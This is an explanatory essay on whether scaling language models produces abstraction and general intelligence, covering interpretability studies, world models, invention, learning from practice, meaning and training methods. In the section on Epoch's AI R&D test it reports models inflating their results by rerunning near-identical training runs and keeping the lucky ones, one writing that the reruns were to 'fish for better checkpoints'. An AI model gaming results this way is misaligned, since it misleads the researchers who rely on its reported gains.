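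In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. At the blank, they attend to the last word of each finished group, which is an A both times, and predict another A. In the late layers, retrieval heads turn that A back into a word by retrieving the word it stands for in the unfinished group, "lamp".

Yang and colleagues tested the first step with pairs of prompts like "cup moon cup" and "moon cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied the activity of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head passed on only the word, this would not change the model's answer. For some early heads, it shifted the answer from "lamp" towards "road", as we would expect if they pass on the variable. They identified the retrieval heads with a similar test that kept the rule but swapped the words in the unfinished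 group.

The heads were also necessary. Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while switching off unimportant heads in the same layers had that effect only once almost every head was off.

The outputs of the early and middle heads mostly depended on the variable, but they kept some trace of the particular words, so they were not fully invariant. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

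### Diverse data and the flip rate

Nobody can easily retrain Llama3-70B on different data, so we can't use it to find out why the mechanism developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules and varied the training data. Webb also worked on the Llama study and the letter-string puzzles.

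They measured the mechanism with a swap. First they averaged the network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. Then, in a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average from the activity, z, at that word and added the second:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z - \bar{z}_{ABA} + \bar{z}_{ABB}$$

The words stay the same, so a network that represents the rule separately from the words should now give the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes to the one required by the opposite rule. It rose with every kind of diversity that Li and Webb tried:

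| What they varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | Nearly 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words with a fixed role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The ten rules used patterns of five words instead of three, so the number of rules wasn't the only difference in that comparison.

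The last row is the clearest example of high accuracy hiding a shortcut. When every word has a fixed role, half of the words appear only as A and half only as B. The network can then learn to complete the prompt without comparing words. It repeats the first word of the unfinished group if the third word of the example is an A word, and the second if it is a B word. Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts was close to 100%, while the flip rate was close to zero. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary passed, presumably because learning the rule was easier than learning every word's role.

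Li and Webb measured the flip rate for this condition on the reversed prompts, so it is not independent of that failure. But the networks trained on 100 words and two rules provide separate evidence. No word had a fixed role, yet when these networks first became accurate on new prompts, their flip rate was only 5%. Li and Webb attribute the low rate to a solution based on word statistics. The flip rate rose sharply with much more training, as in grokking.

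A much smaller network trained on a 50-word vocabulary skipped the statistical stage. By the time it was accurate, its flip rate was 96%, compared with 0% for the larger network. The smaller network took longer to become accurate, but it seems to have lacked the capacity to learn a statistical shortcut. This supports the premise that limited capacity favours general mechanisms. It also suggests that a larger network may keep a shortcut for longer if the data allow one.

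Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling variables, and the mechanism still appeared. It also appeared in plain networks with no attention, which reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs but took about twice as long to learn the task. It is still unclear how a plain network does this. Even the small transformers reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama3-70B. They turned words into variables, but then chose the answer by rotating patterns of activity instead of using the other two kinds of head.

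### Do symbols have to be built in?

These experiments bear on an old dispute about the mind. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought requires the mind to combine symbols according to rules. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, and they doubted that a network of simple units could explain this unless it implemented a symbol system. Gary Marcus later argued that a network would need built-in mechanisms for handling symbols. His evidence included a 1999 study in which seven-month-old babies learned to tell ABA patterns of syllables, such as "ga ti ga", from ABB patterns.

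Yang and colleagues think their results suggest that abstract reasoning may require symbols, as this tradition holds, but contradict its claim that the symbols must be built in. The model solved the problem with something like symbols, though nobody had built them in. A defender of built-in symbols could reply that the design supplied part of the mechanism, because attention heads already compare words and look things up. But the plain networks developed a similar mechanism without any heads, which weakens that reply.

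This is a very small part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. The networks handled two variables in short patterns, while human language nests one structure inside another almost without limit. Transformer reports that some companies are still betting on adding symbols by hand. One is Unreasonable Labs, whose co-founder Yuan Cao thinks a language model alone can't invent truly new ideas because its design and parameters are fixed after training. The experiments above don't test whether a network can create new concepts.

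### Shared concepts and patchwork arithmetic

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a broader method, circuit tracing, to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network from units that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced how these features activate one another. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, mostly the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness. Language-specific features then selected the word.

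When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from a prompt in another language, the model gave a synonym instead. So the concept passed tests of both invariance and intervention. Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did. Berti and colleagues list language-independent neurons among the structures found in other models.

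Circuit tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the Anthropic team tried. Outsiders also can't easily apply such methods to the most capable models of 2026, because their developers don't release the parameters.

The same team found a less tidy method for arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. This shows the weakness of tests that ask a model to state its rule, since a model can give a correct rule but use a different method.

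*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It classifies individual units by what makes them active. One unit, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and to a certain pattern of digits. Suppose that for 478 + 356, some units raise the probability of answers between 800 and 850, others of answers that end in 4, and others of answers with 3 as the middle digit. Together they make 834 the most likely answer, although no single unit performs the addition.

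This method resembles the procedure that McCracken and colleagues describe, since both use several partial clues to narrow down the answer. It is neither a table nor the column method. The five frequencies work for every pair of numbers on the 113-hour clock, but a collection of heuristics works only where there are enough of them, so it could do well on common sums and fail on longer ones. A model that can write and run code avoids this problem because the program does the adding instead of the model.

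### The taxi that got lost

The best-known evidence against internal world models comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. The most accurate network, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from its routes, the map contained streets with physically impossible orientations. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned the street map.

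Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found a good map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the activity pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network output the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It output that turn in 8% of cases when they used the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never when they left the activity unchanged.

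The taxi got lost because the network sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on the map. The network has to store more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the current position became weak late in a ride if the taxi was still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Another intersection's pattern could then take over, and a turn that was legal there might not exist at the taxi's actual location.

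When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout a ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the detour test, the share of rides that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The network still failed in more than a quarter of these detour rides, so a faithful map was not enough for reliable navigation.

The original conclusion is much better supported for networks trained on efficient routes. In a network of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes, only 17.1% of the intersections were easy to identify, and the network completed 0.2% of the detour rides. Random routes visit more of the city in more combinations, so the more varied data again produced the better representation.

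Beckmann and colleagues also followed the training of a smaller network. It first grouped intersections by which turns were legal, and only later distinguished the intersections in each group. GPT-2 had similarly separated classes of verbs before individual verbs.

### Ellipses without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues did a similar experiment with planets. They trained a transformer to predict orbits, which it did very accurately, and then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet. If the network had already represented something like Newton's law of gravity, it should have learned to predict forces easily. Instead, its predictions fitted a nonsensical law.

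*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the network had no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the network still represented space poorly, which matters because the law of gravity depends on distance.

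Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make their predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could see, and tested how well linear probes could recover two kinds of quantity, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Past positions visible | Shape of the orbit | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
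| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the network has a long record of positions, it appears to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so in that case it appears to calculate the force instead, as Isaac Newton would have.

Fitting an ellipse goes beyond recall because it reduces a hundred points to a few numbers and works for orbits the network has never seen. But it would fail if a second large planet disturbed the orbit, whereas the law of gravity would still apply. In these experiments, the ellipse method made better predictions because it is less sensitive to noise, so nothing in training favoured the deeper rule. Similarly, a learner with little time may do better with a catalogue of shapes than with the rule that generates them. More data of the same kind would probably not change this, though orbits with several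 interacting planets might. Liu and colleagues used only probes, which showed that the networks contain these quantities but not that the networks use them.

### Fractured representations

A more general worry is that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the belief that internal representations improve as networks get larger. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, which split one concept into disconnected pieces, and "entangled" ones, which make behaviours that should be independent affect each other. A network that adds numbers would have a fractured representation of carrying if it used one mechanism for 8 + 6 and an unrelated one for 9 + 3. Its answers could all be right, but it would have to learn each improvement to carrying twice.

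The paper's main example is a pair of networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People evolved one of them by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked. Changing a single parameter in that network could alter the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening the mouth. Similar changes to the other network, which was trained in the usual way, mostly distorted the picture. These networks are tiny and each draws only one image, so they show that fractured representations can occur but don't show how common they are in language models.

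Ordinary tests can't detect the problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe and still respond differently to an intervention. One successful intervention can't rule it out either, because it may have reached only one of the pieces. The swap in Li and Webb's experiments is a better test, because they calculated the averages from one set of prompts and applied them to prompts with new words. In their most diverse conditions, the same change worked almost every time, so at least that concept was in one piece. The taxi network, by contrast, was partly entangled, because the pattern for one intersection could activate another.

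## What might more data and computation never supply?

Critics of scaling can accept that networks learn some abstractions from examples and still argue that data-driven systems lack something essential. Critics say these systems can't invent, need far too much experience, stop learning once developers release them, and don't know what words mean. Another argument is that learning human-like behaviour from data is mathematically intractable, so no computer could do it in a reasonable time.

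### Invention

Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs compares a language model to "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the mesh finer, he told Transformer, but some holes always remain. In his view, a trained model can recombine what it has stored but can't form a truly new concept the way our ancestors came up with numbers and entropy. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly attributed language models' early successes with open mathematical problems mainly to searching and recombining existing techniques.

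Later results challenged this view much more strongly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces them from May, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once.

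On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians use those zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

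In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or a new connection found between distant fields. It is too early to say whether Claude created a new type of mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. But Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

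An earlier attempt, which Anthropic describes, drew on decades of work by mathematicians and raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof may also turn out to be an enormous combination of old techniques. That wouldn't support Cao's argument much, though, because if recombination is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it's hard to say which problems it couldn't solve.

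Epoch AI tested a different kind of invention by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model could use 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and had no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper that describes this method.

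Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time, it achieved 15% of the gain. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty will be about 1.9 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

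Finding a proof and finding a training method require different kinds of novelty. In the Riemann case, people had fixed the question long ago and a checker could verify each step with little computation and almost no error, so only the line of argument had to be new. A researcher looking for a training method has to decide what is worth trying, spend computation on every trial, and distinguish real gains from luck. Reinforcement learning is well suited to finding proofs because it can reward correct ones that no person has written.

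Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, offer another explanation for such contrasts. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, where people have already built rigorous abstractions. For other fields, they propose first writing down explicit abstractions, such as networks of related facts, and then using them to generate training material. Epoch's result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since research on training methods has plenty of mathematics and code but no easy way to check results.

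The test also doesn't isolate invention from the ability to carry out an idea, since newer models that apparently knew the human method still failed to match it. The standard was high too, because Epoch compared the models with a published success that many human researchers would presumably fail to match on the same budget. The evidence so far shows that models invent well when ideas take little effort to check, and poorly otherwise. Given the ceiling on imitation, this is a serious problem for the strong scaling claim, but the proofs suggest that the broad claim could still be true.

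### Learning from little experience

The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun thinks that counting words misses most of the data a child learns from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the eyes sending the brain around 2 million bytes a second, or about 115 trillion bytes in total. Llama's training text comes to only 60 trillion bytes, at four bytes per token. On this count, the child has had more data than the machine, whose data is also the wrong kind. However, blind children learn to talk and reason without this visual data, so the number of bytes can't be the whole explanation.

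LeCun also thinks that most systems predict the wrong thing. A model that predicts the next frame of a street video should predict where the car will go, but most of the pixels may belong to leaves moving in the wind. If a pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1), the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs. The model uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details that nobody needs.

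His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, predicts an abstract state instead. An encoder, f, turns the present frame x and the future frame y into short lists of numbers, and a predictor, g, tries to get from one list to the other:

$$\text{loss} = \left\|\, g(f(x)) - f(y) \,\right\|^2$$

The encoder can lower this loss by dropping the leaves and keeping the car, as an abstraction should. It could also do so by giving every frame the same list, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so designers add rules that force the lists to vary. Meta trained one such system, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. According to Transformer, a robot using it could move unfamiliar objects on command.

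This is a good argument against predicting raw video, but a weaker one against predicting text, because words already leave out most surface detail. Someone who writes "the car turned left" doesn't mention the leaves. The Othello and taxi networks also learned abstract states while predicting only raw tokens. And LeCun's approach still needs data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, describes today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Transformer notes that they need much more data and that suitable video is scarce, so startups pay people to film their chores with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

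Some of the data used to train language models seems unnecessary. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best entrants trained on at most 100 million words and did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions. Built-in biases may also give people an advantage. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to the publication Transformer that these biases might make human brains better at learning what matters in the human world, but not at learning in general.

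Another reply is that efficiency doesn't matter. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a single year. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Elisa Freschi objected that the disparity between humans and language models is far too large for this comparison. She thinks a baby recognises a pattern, while a language model relies on sheer quantity.

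Chen and colleagues are right if intelligence is defined by what a system can do, but wrong under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. By his definition, the gap counts against both scaling claims, since reinforcement learning also takes an enormous amount of practice. GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC games complicates this, because it shows that a trained model can learn something new in fewer moves than most people, although the move count excludes its training.

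### Learning after deployment

When training ends, developers fix the model's parameters. Every user then gets a copy with the same parameters, and conversations don't change them, even when a user corrects the model.

Developers could keep adjusting a model's parameters, but training on new material can erase older skills, as it did for rare tasks in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A model that kept changing would also be harder to test for safety. Most products leave the parameters fixed and put what the model should remember into its context, the text it receives with each request. The software around the model might save notes, fetch old documents or summarise earlier conversations.

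Context is a good substitute for remembering facts, instructions and recent conclusions. It is less clearly a substitute for practice, since people don't learn the violin by reading notes about earlier lessons. Context is also limited. An assistant that keeps 200 tokens of notes on each of ten tasks a day would write 500,000 tokens in a 250-day working year and fill a million-token context in two years. A person or the model must then select what to drop.

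Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether taking notes was enough for models to learn Earthborne Rangers, a complicated, little-known card game. Models received the rules and could take notes as they played up to thirty games. Only the final fifth of the games counted, so models could experiment early without lowering their scores. In July, Epoch saw very little evidence of improvement, and the models' scores stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21.

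The researchers could see what the models failed to learn. In this game, damage removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A random player lost 3.5 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and an expert lost about 0.6. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although a strong deck might score twice as much as a weak one. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 points, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

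In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. The summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page doesn't say whether Astra found the trick through practice. More recent results give clearer evidence of learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

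What looked like a basic limitation in July had therefore largely disappeared within months, at least in this game. Such progress may not come from more elaborate memory systems. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes CL-BENCH, which tests models on series of related tasks in six areas, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The test scores how much a system gains from experience, so a strong model doesn't get credit for what it could already do. Simply keeping earlier experience in the context beat the specialised memory products.

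Ten games provide far less practice than ten years in a profession, and nobody has shown that notes can replace that much practice. But developers can combine notes with occasional further training. Teams in the ARC contests, for example, retrained networks on each new puzzle. A pretrained network on its own has neither notes nor further training, so this gap counts mainly against the strong scaling claim.

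### Meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what it means. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to achieve with their words. These intents usually concern something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that a learner trained on text alone has no way to work out how those expressions relate to intents.

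In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it notices which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

At first nobody notices, because small talk is predictable. Then the islander invents a coconut catapult and asks how building one went for the other islander. The octopus may get away with vague praise. Finally, the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer.

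The octopus has read only two people's messages, while a language model can learn from the internet, which contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and home-made weapons. The model could use these to infer that sticks are rigid and bears are dangerous. Bender and Koller would answer that it has only learned more about which words go together. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning may consist largely of relations among concepts. People also understand many words for things they have never encountered, and some for things that don't exist.

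Text can also reveal meaning if its writers say true things. From enough lines of code asserting facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, a learner could work out what the plus sign does. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues proved that assertions are enough for a learner to reproduce the meanings of expressions in some simple languages, where an expression means the same thing everywhere. They also showed that when meaning depends on context, as it often does in English, the task can become impossible for any algorithm. That proof concerns perfect reproduction of meaning, which people don't achieve with each other either.

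Experiments suggest that models can learn a lot about what words mean from text, but some aspects of meaning better than others. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed language models a few examples of directions in a grid made of text. The largest model, GPT-3, could apply related direction words missing from the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grid so that memorised answers would be wrong. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as how emotional a word is, less close on sight, smell and the other senses, and least close on how people use their bodies to interact with the thing a word names. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities.

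That fits Bender and Koller's premise better than their conclusion. Text alone leaves something out, but the loss is partial and other kinds of data reduce it. Their argument applies only to training on form, so it doesn't affect systems that also learn from images, robot data or the results of running code. It counts against the strong scaling claim if the data are all text, but it hardly counts against the broad one.

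### Tractability

Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, including as many examples of human behaviour as she wants and any learning method that runs in a reasonable time. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets a very low standard:

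$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

The symbol s stands for a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in s, and D is the distribution of situations and behaviour that the examples come from. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and 50 of them are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that.

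The proof connects this task to a problem that computer scientists already believe to be hard. Given examples with yes-or-no labels, the problem is to decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose the engineer had a fast method for her task. We could give it the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. The program would have to beat chance if a perfect short program exists, and couldn't if none does. The test would therefore show whether one exists, so her method would also solve the hard problem quickly. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, no such method exists. As situations get longer and more complicated, any method that always works must eventually need an impossible amount of time.

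The proof is much less damaging than it sounds, because it requires the engineer's method to always work. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. The method has to cope with arbitrary distributions, including ones that no human would ever produce. Human behaviour is far more regular than, for example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, which no learner can predict in limited time.

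The same reasoning would seem to rule out learning to recognise handwriting, which networks have done well for decades. Handwriting is easy to learn even though some arbitrary assignments of labels to images are hard to learn. Guerzhoy adds that a sound proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for learning methods favouring some patterns over others.

Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that success with short texts is weak evidence about long, complicated situations, since their theorem concerns how difficulty grows. But they would have to show that human behaviour itself is one of the hard cases. Their proof doesn't do this, so the theorem doesn't yet count against either scaling claim. If someone did show it, both claims would be in doubt, along with every other plan to learn human-like behaviour from examples.

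### How experts judge the gaps

In a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't separate larger pretraining from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so it isn't clear which kind of scaling they doubted. The survey also came before most of the results in this section.

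People who build these systems are also divided. Ilya Sutskever, who did much to establish scaling, thinks 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He expects new ideas to matter more but doesn't say which ones. Demis Hassabis gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, which puts him somewhere between Sutskever and the optimists.

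Chen and colleagues, four professors at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. They write that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and that we should judge machines the same way. Johnson explains in the university's account of the essay that it sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had met the lower two, and they don't require the highest of machines because we don't require it of people.

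Evidence for their view includes a test in which people talking by text judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a body or goals of its own. Stephen Hawking, for example, interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

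In a short response in *Nature* and a longer one online, Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that developers can train for benchmarks and that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one example, people and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. Their objection about process still holds, but their claim that success on open problems shows only recombination looks much weaker after the proofs of late 2026.

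In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the essay's reliance on behaviour. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could carry on any typed conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe but thinks its size doesn't affect the argument. Size does affect what we should conclude about real systems, because no network has room for that table. A network that converses well on any subject must therefore be using a more compact method, and researchers can look inside it to find out what that method is.

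Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, calls the comparison between people and models a "fictitious symmetry" because the two aren't directly comparable. We take our idea of intelligence from human minds, whereas engineers designed language models to predict tokens. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the essay's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that a mind is whatever behaves like one. Both objections matter if the question is whether models think, but less so if general intelligence means being able to do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks.

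Paid work gives a rough measure of that range. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The projects took the original professionals about 29 hours each on average. People compare an AI system's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good.

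The best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is very fast progress, but the best system still failed more than half of the projects. The index leaves out work that requires dealing with clients in person or working in a team.

The Remote Labor Index counts a project with one serious flaw as a failure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave partial credit when they tested models on their own organisation's work, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. A system that did two-thirds of every project well and botched the rest would get a similar score on their test but zero on the Remote Labor Index.

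## How are today's systems built, and where does their breadth come from?

The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 publish little about how those models are trained. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meta have described their openly released models in more detail, and as far as outsiders can tell, the main stages are the same everywhere. At each stage, people make some of the decisions and training determines the rest.

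### Choosing what a model reads

People decide which text goes into pretraining, often with help from other models. In 2024 researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had a language model score about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, a small model trained on the selected pages scored 37%, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of the original text.

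Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to train on. About half of Llama 3's training text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was in languages other than English. Meta chose this mixture after trying several on small models.

Some of the training text is synthetic. For Kimi K2, released in 2025, Moonshot had a model reword useful passages. In one experiment, a model trained ten times on the same passages answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while a model trained once on each of ten different rewordings answered 28.9%. The facts were the same, so the varied wording must have helped, as variety did in the experiments on symbolic mechanisms.

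Engineers design the network as well. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small subnetworks called experts. In a typical layer, each token passes through eight of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token. The engineers chose those numbers, but training determines what each expert does and which tokens it receives.

### Examples, preferences and practice

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they often collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a second network to give each answer a score, r. A common formula connects the scores to people's choices:

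$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. When OpenAI tried this on GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The small model had learned to use its knowledge in the way people wanted. A few tens of thousands of examples and comparisons can't have given it more knowledge of the world than the large model had.

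The next stage is practice with checkable answers. A practice environment for coding might contain a broken program, tools for editing and running it, and a set of hidden tests. The model gets a reward only if the tests pass. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for its V3.2 model of December 2025, and spent more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining. In one environment, the model must write a travel plan that meets a long list of restrictions. Such a plan is hard to write but easy for a program to check.

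DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If attempt i earns a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward and s the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

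In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, people choose the tasks, the checker and the time limits, but the model has to find its own way of reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained model it had trained this way without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers also got longer and it began to recheck its work, though it wasn't rewarded for either.

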